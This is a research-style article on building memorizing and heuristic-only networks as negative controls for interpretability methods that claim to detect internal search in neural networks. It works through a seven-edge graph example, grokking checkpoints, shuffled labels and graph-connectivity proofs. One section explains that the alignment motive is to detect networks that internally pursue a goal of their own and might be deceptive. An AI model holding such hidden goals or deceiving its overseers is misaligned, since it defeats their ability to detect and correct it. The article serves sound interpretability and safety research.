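# Memorizing and heuristic-only networks as negative controls for search detection

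## Search, lookup and local heuristics on a small graph

A negative control for search detection is a trained neural network that does not search. Interpretability researchers have reported that some networks solve route-finding problems by searching internally, joining up the connections of a map until they find which first move leads to the goal. The evidence comes from reading the network's internal values, altering them, or scoring how much each one contributes to the answer. The same methods should find no search in a network that only recalls stored answers or follows a rule of thumb. Any search detected in such a network is a false positive, and a method's false-positive rate is the share of non-searching networks in which it detects search. No published study appears to have measured that rate across a set of such networks, though there are results on close substitutes, such as networks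 with random weights.

### One graph, three ways to answer

The maps are graphs, made of points (vertices) joined by one-way connections (directed edges). This one has eight vertices and seven edges: S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D, B→F, C→G and D→E. The start is S, the goal is G, and the task is to name the first step, which has to be A or B.

A network that searches joins single edges into paths while it processes the question. A leads to C, and C leads to G, so the route is S-A-C-G and the answer is A. The network has to look three steps from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong one, and that number is the problem's lookahead. Joining edges in a different order still counts as search, whether the network traces back from G to C to A or works out in parallel which vertices every vertex can reach.

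A memorizing network works as a lookup table instead of searching the graph. Each row holds one question and its answer. The table for this graph needs 14 rows, one for each ordered pair in which the second vertex is reachable from the first. The network fails on any pair that has no row.

A heuristic-only network answers from a local or statistical cue without joining edges into paths. For example, it might use the rule "go to the neighbour with more outgoing edges". A has one outgoing edge and B has two, so the network would answer B, but no path leads from B to G.

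| Start | Goal | Distance | Correct first step | Answer of the degree rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | A | 1 | A | B (wrong) |
| S | B | 1 | B | B |
| S | C | 2 | A | B (wrong) |
| S | D | 2 | B | B |
| S | E | 3 | B | B |
| S | F | 2 | B | B |
| S | G | 3 | A | B (wrong) |
| A | C | 1 | C | C |
| A | G | 2 | C | C |
| B | D | 1 | D | D |
| B | E | 2 | D | D |
| B | F | 1 | F | D (wrong) |
| C | G | 1 | G | G |
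| D | E | 1 | E | E |

The degree rule doesn't use the goal, yet it gets 10 of the 14 rows right, including the three-step route from S to E. So a correct answer on a long route is weak evidence of search, and a decent overall score isn't much stronger.

A small change to the graph distinguishes search, the degree rule and the lookup table. Swapping the targets of the last two edges turns C→G and D→E into C→E and D→G. Every vertex keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges, and nothing within two steps of S changes, but the route to G is now S-B-D-G. A network that searches changes its answer from A to B. The degree rule answers B on both graphs, while a table that stores "from S to G, take A" answers A on both.

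### Where the graph is stored

The swap works only if the network's input includes the new edges. It does for an in-context graph, because each example has a new graph and the input lists its edges. An in-weights graph is one fixed graph that the network learns during training, and the input contains only the question.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used path-star graphs, in which several separate paths of equal length run out from one root. In an older version of the task, the prompt listed a fresh path-star graph each time, and models trained to predict the next token failed even on small ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on the single edges of one giant graph and on complete routes to some of its endpoints. The model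 then gave correct routes to the remaining endpoints, even on massive graphs, although it had never seen those routes whole.

When the graph is stored in the weights, experimenters usually hold out questions in this way instead of doing the swap. This would be a poor test on the seven-edge graph. If training omits the row for S and G, a network that guesses at random still picks A half the time, so an experimenter needs a larger graph and many held-out pairs.

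Memorizing also takes a much smaller table when the graph is fixed, because 14 rows are enough. If the graph comes in context and its eight letters are shuffled afresh for each example, the same shape yields 8! = 40,320 different graphs, and a full table needs 564,480 rows. A network can still memorize a short list of training examples, but that list covers only a small part of the task.

A network may also fail to use a graph that is printed in its prompt. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025), transformers received subgraphs of one larger graph and had to find paths in them. When the larger graph had 50 vertices, the models' paths existed in it more often than in the subgraph they were given. The models had probably memorized the larger graph and kept relying on it.

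### Probes, patching and attribution

Between input and output a network computes long lists of numbers, its activations. The three families of methods treat them differently.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from the activations, such as the distance to the goal. If it predicts that distance on fresh examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall that probing work of the late 2010s produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, and they warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information alone. In the lookup table, for example, each of the 14 rows has one fixed distance, so a probe that can tell the rows apart can learn the distances by itself, even though the network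 never computed them.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run and checks whether the output changes. For example, we can run the network on "S to G" and on "S to E", then copy an activation from the G run into the E run. If the answer changes from B to A, the activation carried information that affects the answer. This is causal evidence, which a probe doesn't provide. But that information may only be the identity of the goal, which a lookup table uses as much as a search does.

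Attribution methods score how much each input or internal component contributes to the output, for instance by deleting it and measuring the change. When the seven-edge graph is in context, high scores for A→C and C→G would look like a trace of the route A→C→G. Researchers can also use the scores to link internal components into a diagram of the computation, which they then have to interpret.

### The dead salmon

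Laboratory scientists check instruments that might give false detections by running them on cases where they already know the answer. A sound test should report nothing on a negative control, which lacks the thing the test looks for, and should detect that thing in a positive control, which has it. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) give the example of a screen for compounds that stop bacteria from growing a protective film, in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*. Samples with no compound should show no inhibition, and samples with an antibiotic of proven effect should show complete inhibition. If either control fails, the results for the new compounds may not be reliable. Hunter and colleagues also point out that the usage of "negative control" varies a good deal between studies. For search detection, it means a network that does not search.

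*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes the best-known negative control in brain imaging. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner records a signal from each small block (voxel) of its field of view as a stand-in for neural activity. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the significance threshold, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

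The error was failing to correct for multiple comparisons. A threshold of p < 0.001 produces about one false alarm per thousand tests of pure noise, so roughly 8,000 tests should produce about eight. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so the false alarms can cluster and look like a brain region. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at relaxed thresholds. The mistake was common at the time. In the full journal article on the experiment, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 67 of 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had reported results without correction.

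Finding no brain activity in a dead salmon isn't enough to show that a method works, since a scanner that was switched off would also find none. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Go Figure* that strict thresholds in brain imaging also hide meaningful effects. These are reasons to pair every negative control with a positive one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. It defines a dead salmon narrowly, as a full analysis that returns an explanation for a system containing no relevant mechanism. It collects cases from probing, attribution and causal methods, mostly on networks with random weights, and proposes a statistical test against such networks.

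A memorizing network is a harder control than the salmon. The salmon's signal was noise, and correcting for the number of tests removed it. A memorizing network is trained, responds differently to each question, and answers correctly. Its activations contain the start and the goal, so a probe that decodes distance from them may be detecting real information, and correcting for multiple tests will not remove that result. The mistake is to infer that the network searched for the distance because the distance is decodable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes this mistake separately, as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Untrained networks catch part of this problem, but testing whether a method can distinguish search from the other ways a trained network can get the right answer requires networks that answer correctly in those ways.

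### Why detect search, and whether the line holds

Much of the interest in detecting search comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In some accounts of how alignment could fail, a network learns, as a by-product of training, to search over possible actions for ones that achieve a goal of its own, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a forum post drafted mostly in 2022, describes two uses for a detector. Researchers who found the search process might be able to identify its goal, or even replace that goal while keeping the network's capabilities. If they conclusively found no search, that would suggest that the network generalizes less well and is less likely to be deceptive. By that reasoning, both kinds of error matter, because a false positive would lead researchers to look for a goal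 that isn't there, and a false negative would wrongly reassure them.

Alignment researchers proposed using small transformers trained to solve mazes to practise detecting search. They defined a heuristic as any shortcut learned in training, such as the memorized solution to a pattern that recurs across mazes, and search as explicitly considering later steps while choosing the next one. They planned to distinguish the two partly by behaviour, since a network that searches should do better on larger mazes, or on mazes from a different generator, than one that relies on memorized patterns. They also planned to score decisions at forks, and to measure a maze's difficulty using a solver that makes legal moves but chooses randomly at forks. To examine the network's internals, they would train probes to predict whether a given cell lay on the remaining path, patch activations, and try to change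 the network's goal. They acknowledged that sophisticated search might be hard to distinguish from crude heuristics that happened to be good enough, and that a network might memorize every maze or learn heuristics without ever searching.

*Searching for Searching for Search* doubts that search can be separated from heuristics in a neural network. It starts from the researcher Abram Demski's distinction between selection, which can generate and evaluate many candidates before choosing one, and control, which produces a single output by rule, as a thermostat does. The post treats control as a set of heuristics and argues that neural networks blur the two categories. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps to compute an answer. It can't run a search of unbounded length and has to approximate one with a series of heuristics, which means that its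 "search" is also made up of heuristics. The post attempts a definition broad enough to cover every kind of search, but calls it useless because it gives no guidance on what to look for.

Fixed depth rules out unbounded search, but a network can still search a limited distance. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can carry out a search policy with a lookahead of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. After the network gathers each vertex's neighbours, every further layer doubles the radius of the gathered region, because a vertex that has its two-step surroundings can merge them with those of the vertices at their edge. Four layers give a lookahead of three steps, enough for the route from S to G, and ten layers give 129. This proof shows that suitable weights exist, but their proof that training can find such weights covers only two-layer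 networks that write out their search one step at a time.

On a small graph, it is enough to define search narrowly, as composing edges at run time to find which step leads to the goal. This definition has consequences one can check, such as the answer changing when C→G and D→E swap endpoints. As the forum post predicts for any narrow definition, it misses other kinds of search, such as search over abstract features of a problem. So calling a network a negative control means only that it doesn't compose edges.

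Some networks are still hard to classify. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute their model's success to what they call geometric memory. During training, the model learns representations of the vertices whose positions reflect distance across the whole graph, even between vertices that never appeared together. It can then find a route roughly by moving closer to the goal at each step. Such a model answers questions it has never seen, so it isn't a memorizing network, and its cue is hardly local. Yet it seems to have done much of the joining of edges during training, leaving little for run time. A probe for distance would probably do very well on it. It seems wiser to leave such models out of a set of negative controls than to force them into a category.

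Other networks can learn both an algorithm and a heuristic. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), a simplified one-layer transformer could learn a proper algorithm for deciding whether two vertices are connected when no two connected vertices in the training graphs were more than three steps apart. When training also included graphs with distances of four, which exceeded the model's capacity, it struggled to learn the algorithm and began to rely on a heuristic for those graphs. A network can therefore be described as not searching only for a particular range of inputs and at a particular point in training, since a memorizing network may start to generalize if training continues (researchers call this grokking).

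The definition also doesn't cover whether a process is dangerous, only whether it composes edges. *Searching for Searching for Search* argues that if search is important to identify, so is a control process that imitates it, and the definition doesn't address that argument.

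## Networks that memorize: how they are made and what they contain

A negative control should resemble the networks that researchers study, so it should come from ordinary training rather than from writing a lookup table into the weights by hand. But networks trained in the ordinary way tend to learn a rule if the data contain one. To get around this, experimenters can save the network before it generalizes, choose settings under which it never does, shuffle the answers so that there is no rule, or train one graph into the weights and hold out some of the questions.

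The usual evidence that a network has memorized is that it answers its training questions correctly but does no better than chance on new ones. This evidence is stronger when there are more new questions. Suppose every question offers 10 possible first steps and the experimenter holds out 300 questions. Guessing gets about 30 right, and any score from 20 to 40 is consistent with guessing. A network that composed edges on 2% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 35, so the test would miss it. The test also covers only the network's outputs, and a network can contain much of a general solution that doesn't yet affect them.

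### Stopping before the network generalizes

To make a pre-grokking checkpoint, the experimenter trains a network on a small random subset of all possible questions and saves it often. The training uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. It continues until accuracy on the held-out questions jumps, which confirms that this network groks. The experimenter then goes back to a checkpoint that fits the training questions but fails on the held-out ones.

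The classic study of what happens between memorization and generalization is *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113 (keeping the remainder after division by 113), using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon fitted those pairs, and they generalized to the others after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They found that the finished network converts each number into rotations around a circle at five frequencies, combines the rotations with trigonometric identities, and reads off the sum.

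Knowing the five frequencies, they could look for the algorithm in earlier checkpoints. They removed those frequencies from the outputs and measured the error on the training pairs. Removing them should barely hurt a lookup table, whose outputs spread over many frequencies, but it should ruin the general algorithm. They also tried keeping only the five frequencies.

Until epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its error on both training and test pairs stayed flat, but removing the frequencies hurt its performance more and more. The network was therefore switching from the memorized table to the algorithm, even on the pairs it had memorized. Test accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed what remained of the table.

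A checkpoint from epoch 9,000 is an unreliable negative control because it passes the behavioural test for memorization although the general circuit has largely formed. If the task were route-finding and a method indicated search in such a checkpoint, the result might well be correct. A checkpoint from before epoch 1,400 would be safer, but the experimenter can locate that boundary only after working out the algorithm that the trained network uses. Nanda and colleagues describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task.

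### Two-step questions over stored facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses a task much closer to route-finding than modular addition, which has no paths. The researchers generated a random graph of 2,000 entities, each with 20 labelled edges to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. A two-step question names an entity and two relations, as in "the birthplace of this person's wife", and the answer lies two edges away. The entity in the middle (here, the wife) is called the bridge. Because the question gives both relations, the network doesn't have to choose between branches, but it must join two edges.

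Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and some of the two-step questions. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on unseen two-step questions had never passed 9.2%. Reaching near-perfect accuracy on the unseen questions took roughly 50 times as many training steps as fitting the training data.

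Wang and colleagues then examined checkpoints saved during training. They used the logit lens, which translates an internal state into the output word it most resembles, to read the activations, and patching to see which states affected the answer. In the finished network, the lower layers look up the bridge and the upper layers use it to look up the answer. Before grokking, the logit lens already showed the bridge in the middle of the network, but the bridge's causal connection to the answer was very weak. They concluded that the network at that stage was very likely memorizing most of its two-step answers by linking the entity and both relations directly to the answer.

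Even a network that stored every two-step answer in a table would have to compute the bridge at the first relation. These transformers process their input from left to right, so the activations there can't depend on the second relation. They are the same activations that the network uses to answer the single-fact question, whose answer is the bridge. Someone who read the bridge from these activations using the logit lens alone could easily mistake it for the first half of a composition.

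Wang and colleagues attribute the later switch to how much each circuit has to store. At a ratio of 7.2 two-step questions to each single fact they could draw on, the memorizing circuit stores the 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step answers. The generalizing circuit needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 entries, and weight decay favours the circuit that stores less. Raising the ratio makes the switch happen sooner. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training data, which leaves no usable checkpoint from before grokking. A low ratio is therefore better for making a memorizing network this way.

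*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) reports that grokked and non-grokked transformers follow the same reasoning path. This would undermine the whole recipe if "non-grokked" meant a checkpoint that is still memorizing, because such a checkpoint would already be composing edges and could not serve as a negative control.

But the non-grokked network in this comparison also generalized, and did so faster. He et al. used the same kind of data and reserved 2,000 of the 40,000 facts. One network saw the reserved facts only as single facts and had to work out two-step questions about them. Its performance settled only after a million training steps. The comparison network also trained on two-step questions that used each reserved fact, both as the first step and as the second. It needed fewer than 300,000 training steps, and whenever it answered correctly, the bridge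 appeared in its middle layers, as in the slow network. The experiment therefore compares two routes to a generalizing network. It covers only transformers that reuse the same weights in successive layers, and He et al. caution that the results may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

The slow network's history is more directly relevant to checkpoints. It had fitted its training data by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to recover the right bridge for questions about the reserved facts, but it learned to get from the bridge to the answer only later. So for a long stretch it answered these questions wrongly while containing half of the right computation. Going further, He and colleagues argue that the path exists early for the other facts, and that grokking mostly brings the reserved facts into it. However, they trace the path with the logit lens, and Wang and colleagues'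 patching results show that a readable bridge may have little influence on the answer.

He and colleagues also found a reverse case, which they call fake grokking. When the extra questions used the reserved facts only as the second step, the network's accuracy on unseen questions rose late, as in grokking, but the network did not reach its answers by correctly recovering the bridge. An experimenter who relied on the accuracy curve would have chosen this network as a positive control.

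A pre-grokking checkpoint is a clean negative control only if it comes from very early in training and someone has shown that the general circuit hasn't started to form. Later checkpoints are more useful as a series, because a sound method should detect more composition as the circuit grows. A method that returns the same result at every checkpoint is probably measuring something else.

### Runs that fit the data and never generalize

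Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. One way to avoid a partly formed generalizing circuit is therefore to train on a small part of the questions with little or no weight decay, continue long after the network has fitted them, and check that held-out accuracy is still at chance when training ends.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained seven such transformers on addition modulo 97. With strong weight decay, 14 of their first 15 networks generalized within 25,000 steps. The remaining network and six others trained with weaker weight decay became the negative controls. All the transformers had memorized their training data within the first 250 steps.

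"Never" here means within the training budget. The transformers that did grok needed between 6,500 and 21,000 steps, so one that hasn't generalized by step 25,000 may only be slow. A longer run helps rule this out. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained transformers of several sizes on one-digit sums and differences, leaving out the four that combine 5 and 7. The smallest network, with about 1,500 parameters, got all four right on all ten attempts at each. The three larger ones got none right, and the largest, with over 10 million parameters, still failed after 1.5 million steps. Ample capacity seems to make memorization more stable, although four held-out questions are weak evidence of how a network answers the other 196.

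A network that fails on held-out questions may also contain a circuit that started to form and stalled. Mehendale and Chopra's results show why this matters. They tested whether a rise in a particular score could give early warning of grokking. The score measures how closely a network's weights follow regular waves, as the weights of the rotation algorithm do, and other researchers had used it to tell generalizing neurons from memorizing ones. It rose past the alarm threshold in nearly every transformer that later grokked, but also in all seven that didn't.

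These seven alarms have two possible explanations. The score may rise in any network as training proceeds, or the seven networks may have built part of the rotation algorithm without finishing it. Mehendale and Chopra could decide between the two because they had also trained five multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks, on randomly permuted answers. No rotation algorithm could help those networks, yet the alarm went off in all five, which supports the first explanation. In total, the signal gave false alarms in all twelve networks, but it was meant to detect grokking on arithmetic, and search detection has no comparable count.

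Mehendale and Chopra did separate the groups with a different measurement, the effective rank of the weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a matrix uses. In one important matrix, effective rank fell by about 60% in the transformers that grokked and by 15% to 23% in the seven that didn't. An experimenter working with graphs could use effective rank as a second check on a supposed memorizer, but would first have to show that it also falls when a network learns to search.

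### Shuffled answers

One way to make a network memorize is to reassign the answers to the usual questions at random and train the network until it reproduces them. Random answers leave no rule for it to discover. They must be assigned once, before training, and then stay fixed. In one run in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the random answers changed at every pass through the data, and the network's accuracy on them stayed near chance.

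High training accuracy proves memorization here, because a network can beat chance on random answers only by storing them. Held-out questions only check that the experimenter shuffled the answers properly. Training accuracy needs to be close to 100%, though. Mehendale and Chopra's permuted-answer networks reached 90%, so they had not stored every answer.

The shuffle also has to change enough of the answers. If an experimenter keeps every answer on the seven-edge graph legal by choosing at random among the starting vertex's neighbours, the shuffled table will agree with the true one on nine of the 14 rows on average, because four rows have only one legal answer and the other ten have two. That is only one fewer than the degree rule gets right. A graph with many branches at each vertex avoids this problem. Allowing illegal answers also avoids it, but the network then no longer appears to be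 finding routes.

Shuffling the labels removes any benefit from computing the true answer, but the activations may still contain information about it. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained image classifiers after randomly redrawing between 20% and 100% of the training labels. With one exception, a probe on at least one layer of these networks predicted the true labels of new images significantly better than the network did. Probes built with the true training labels were usually even more accurate, and in one case their accuracy was 338% higher than the network's. Earlier researchers cited in the paper had avoided probing such networks because they expected the measurements to be "entirely meaningless".

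The percentages are large partly because the networks' accuracy was low. Some of the information may also come directly from the input, since pictures of the same thing tend to look alike whatever their labels. Likewise, a network trained on shuffled routes still has to distinguish the rows of its table, which is all that a distance probe needs. If only 20% of the answers are random, the rule still holds for most of the data and training still favors learning it, so a negative control needs all of its answers shuffled.

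Mehendale and Chopra offer some direct evidence that training on permuted answers doesn't produce a general circuit. They took pairs of perceptrons that had grokked the same task from different random starting weights, and rotated the hidden activations of one to line up with those of the other. The second network's output layer then had 95.8% accuracy on the first network's rotated activations. The same procedure gave between 0.6% and 1.4% accuracy, when guessing would give about 1%, for networks with random weights, networks trained on random labels and networks that had grokked a different task.

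Estimating a detection method's error rate requires many networks trained on shuffled labels. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that perfectly memorize the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs, depending on their starting weights. A method may therefore find search in one memorizing network but not in another trained on the same labels.

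### One graph in the weights

The last recipe uses an in-weights graph. The experimenter trains the network on every edge, by asking which vertices are neighbours, and on some of the start-goal pairs. Chance-level accuracy on the remaining pairs counts as evidence of memorization, because the network has learned all the edges but doesn't join them into paths.

In practice, networks often pass this test. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used path-star graphs of up to 50,000 vertices, with paths of 6 to 10 steps. In their hardest version, they trained a model only on the edges and on the first step of 75% of the routes. The model then predicted the first step of the other routes with up to 100% accuracy, although the routes shared no edges. They argue that this would be very hard to learn if the network stored edges as separate associations, because it would have to chain up to ten lookups without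 feedback on the intermediate ones.

They then dropped the route questions and trained only on single edges. The model's representation of the last vertex on a path was still closer to that of the path's first vertex than to those of other paths' first vertices, although the two had never appeared together in training. When they later trained such models on first steps only, the models did well on unseen paths. So a network trained only on edges can already contain a map of the whole graph, even though it would fail a test on routes because it hasn't been taught to answer such questions.

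Noroozizadeh and colleagues study a simpler two-layer model and trace the map to a spectral bias, a tendency of training to favour the strongest large-scale patterns in a graph. They argue that a preference for compact storage doesn't explain the map, because it forms even when a lookup would be just as compact. A matrix *A* can represent the graph, with a 1 for every pair of joined vertices and a 0 for every other pair. If each edge counts in both directions, *A* splits into a sum of patterns, *A* = Σ *λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ*. Each eigenvector *vᵢ* assigns a number to every vertex, and *λᵢ* is the strength of the pattern. The matrix power *Aˡ* counts the walks of *l* steps between any two vertices, and it consists of the same patterns with strengths *λᵢˡ*. The strongest patterns therefore dominate at long range, so a network that stores mostly those patterns has stored long-range closeness along with the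 edges.

Without S and F, the seven-edge graph contains the chains A–C–G and B–D–E. The strongest positive pattern on the first chain has strength √2 and gives A, C and G the values 1/2, √2/2 and 1/2. With this pattern alone, the stored link between A and C is √2 × 1/2 × √2/2 = 0.5. The link between A and G, which share no edge, is √2 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.35, and the link between B and G is 0. A network given the goal G can therefore choose A over B by comparing these last two numbers, without visiting C. In a complete table of edges, the chain's other patterns cancel the 0.35 exactly, so both links are 0 and comparing them cannot separate A from B.

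Such a network would show many of the signs that researchers treat as evidence of search. Its activations would contain distances to the goal, its answer would change when the goal changes, and it would be correct on routes absent from its training data, even though it joined the edges during training, not while answering.

Longer training on whole routes can also lead a network to treat a path of several edges as a single edge. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, trained transformers on routes through graphs of 1,000 vertices that fall into densely connected communities. Accuracy rose to nearly perfect and then declined, in one case from 0.97 to 0.85, as the models began to use edges that didn't exist. In the graph whose errors they examined, the most common mistake was a jump to a vertex three steps away. They suspect that the models come to associate vertices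 that often occur in the same training routes as if they were neighbours.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found a way to get a pure lookup, which they tried on very small graphs. The map forms when training can change the vertices' representations (embeddings). If the experimenter freezes the embeddings at random values and trains a single layer on top, the network can fit the edges only as separate associations. In wide networks trained on the same graphs with nothing frozen, the lookup appeared after two training steps and the map after about a hundred, so a checkpoint from the first few steps may be another option.

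### A stored graph that overrides the prompt

The April 2026 study by Dai and colleagues also describes a memorizing phase in networks given a graph in the prompt. They generated one random graph with 10 vertices and listed 225,808 of its subgraphs, which gave nearly four million route-finding examples. Each prompt contained the edges of one subgraph, and the correct route could use only those edges. They scored each answer separately on whether its edges existed in the full graph and whether they existed in the prompt.

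Early in training, the transformer produced routes that were valid in the full graph but often used edges missing from the prompt. It later learned to use only the edges in the prompt. Dai and colleagues call the early behaviour path reuse. When they trained on 0.1% of the data, roughly 4,000 examples, it persisted no matter how long they trained. The circuit-tracing study with a 50-vertex graph had found the same bias toward the larger graph, and Dai and colleagues also show when it occurs and how to prolong it.

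Such a network is a convenient negative control for search over the prompt, because the experimenter can test it directly by removing an edge from the prompt. If the route used that edge and the answer doesn't change, the network wasn't searching the prompt, and a method that reports a search through the listed edges is wrong. The network is a doubtful control for search in general, though, because it may still be composing edges of the graph stored in its weights. A graph of 10 vertices has only 90 ordered pairs of start and goal, so a small lookup table would also explain the routes, and accuracy scores can't distinguish the two.

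### The cleanest control and its cost

A network trained on answers that were fully shuffled once, before training, is the cleanest negative control of the four. If a method reports search in this network, the report is a false positive, because random answers leave a search circuit nothing to compute. In the other three controls (a pre-grokking checkpoint, a run that never generalized and a network with a stored graph), the method may have found a partly formed search circuit.

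A network trained on shuffled answers is a less realistic control because it gives wrong directions, whereas the networks that researchers want to understand give right ones. Its training also doesn't encourage it to learn which vertices lie near each other, so its activations may contain less information about the graph than those of a network that memorized true routes. A method could therefore correctly report no search in shuffled networks and still mistake a memorized table of correct answers for search. Freezing random embeddings also makes a control less realistic, since the networks under study learn theirs.

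A reasonable compromise would be to train networks in pairs with the same architecture, questions and starting weights. One learns a small set of true answers without weight decay, and the other learns the same answers shuffled. If a detector reports search in the network trained on shuffled answers, that is a false positive. If it reports search only in the other network, the result is ambiguous even if that network fails every held-out question, and the experimenter would have to rule out a partial circuit before counting it as an error.

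## Networks that use local heuristics: proofs and training experiments

An experimenter can identify a memorizing network by its chance-level accuracy on held-out questions. This test misses a heuristic-only network, because a good heuristic also works on new questions. The degree rule, for example, worked on 10 of the 14 rows for the seven-edge graph. To identify a heuristic-only network, the experimenter has to know which cue it uses or show in some other way that it doesn't join edges.

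In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Qilin Ye, Deqing Fu, Robin Jia and Vatsal Sharan give the most detailed account of how ordinary training produces such a cue. The network must decide, for every pair of vertices in a graph with two-way edges, whether a path connects them. It doesn't have to choose a first step, but joining edges to find the answer still counts as search.

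### Why each layer triples the reach

Ye and colleagues prove their results for a simplified model, the Disentangled Transformer. Its input is the graph's adjacency matrix *M*, the table of 1s and 0s that records which vertices are joined, with 1s added on the diagonal. An ordinary transformer layer adds its result to the existing activations, which blends old and new. The simplified model writes each result beside the old activations, so both stay readable. It starts from *h* = [*I*, *M*], where *I* is the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere), and every layer extends this to

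[*h*, (1/*n*) · ReLU(*h W hᵀ*) · *h*].

Here *n* is the number of vertices, *W* holds the layer's learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU term gives every pair of vertices a score. Each vertex then receives a sum of the other vertices' rows, weighted by those scores. Finally, the model adds up its blocks, and a positive entry in the total means "connected".

Suppose that every vertex's row marks the vertices within *r* steps of it, and that *W* is the identity matrix. The score for two vertices then measures how much their rows overlap, so it is positive whenever they are at most 2*r* steps apart. A vertex can therefore copy the row of another vertex 2*r* steps away, and that row extends *r* steps further. The new row covers 3*r* steps. The input covers one step, so one layer covers three, two layers cover nine, and *L* layers cover 3^L. With these weights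 the model is right about every pair in any graph whose diameter is at most 3^L. (The diameter here is the longest distance between two connected vertices.)

No other nonnegative weights can raise this limit. If some layer ever gives a positive score to two unconnected vertices, one can copy the few edges responsible into a new graph, next to a separate chain of 3^L + 1 steps, and the same error will occur there. If no layer ever does so, each layer can at most triple the distance over which the model detects connections, so the model misses the connection between the two ends of the chain. Either way, it fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. A graph with (7/3) · 3^L + 2 vertices is large enough to hold the chain and the copied edges, which means 9 vertices for one layer and 23 for two.

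Trained networks had the same limit even when their weights could be negative. Two-layer models on random 24-vertex graphs were at least 99% accurate for pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models on random 64-vertex graphs were equally accurate up to 27 steps. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to 9 steps.

### Composing edges and counting degrees

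Renaming the vertices of a graph doesn't change which of them are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer of the model respects this symmetry and has nonnegative weights, the weights of each layer must have the form

*W* = *A* ⊗ *I* + *B* ⊗ *J*.

*J* is the *n* × *n* matrix of 1s, and *A* and *B* are small matrices of coefficients. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which makes *W* a grid of *n* × *n* blocks. Each block is a multiple of *I* plus a multiple of *J*, with the multipliers given by the matching entries of *A* and *B*. Training from random weights produced models close to this form.

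Suppose two vertices have rows *x* and *y* in *M*. The first part scores them by *x I yᵀ* = Σ *xₖyₖ*, which counts the vertices that appear in both rows. This score is positive only if the two vertices are neighbours or share a neighbour, so repeating it layer by layer joins edges into paths. The second part scores them by *x J yᵀ* = (Σ *xₖ*)(Σ *yₖ*), the product of the two row totals. Each row total is the vertex's degree plus one, so this score depends only on how many neighbours each vertex has.

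In a graph made of two separate ten-vertex cliques (groups in which every vertex is joined to every other), two vertices in the same clique have an overlap of 10 and a product of 100. Two vertices in different cliques have the same product but an overlap of 0. Ye and colleagues call the overlap part the algorithmic channel and the product part the heuristic channel. In later layers the heuristic channel can multiply counts of longer walks instead of degrees, but it still doesn't check whether two neighbourhoods touch.

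In a random graph, the degrees of two vertices help predict whether they are connected by a path. If a graph has 20 vertices and each possible edge is present with probability 0.08, the average vertex has about 1.5 neighbours. Around four vertices have none, and most of the rest usually belong to one large cluster. Two vertices with several neighbours each are therefore very likely connected.

### Near-perfect on random graphs, near zero on chains and cliques

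Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of this kind. Each graph appeared only once, and more than 10^57 are possible, so a lookup table wouldn't have helped. The networks were almost perfect on held-out random graphs, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains or two separate ten-vertex cliques. Adding layers and trying many other training settings didn't fix this. Two layers can handle the nine steps between the ends of each chain, and vertices in a clique are only one step apart, so lack of depth can't explain the failures.

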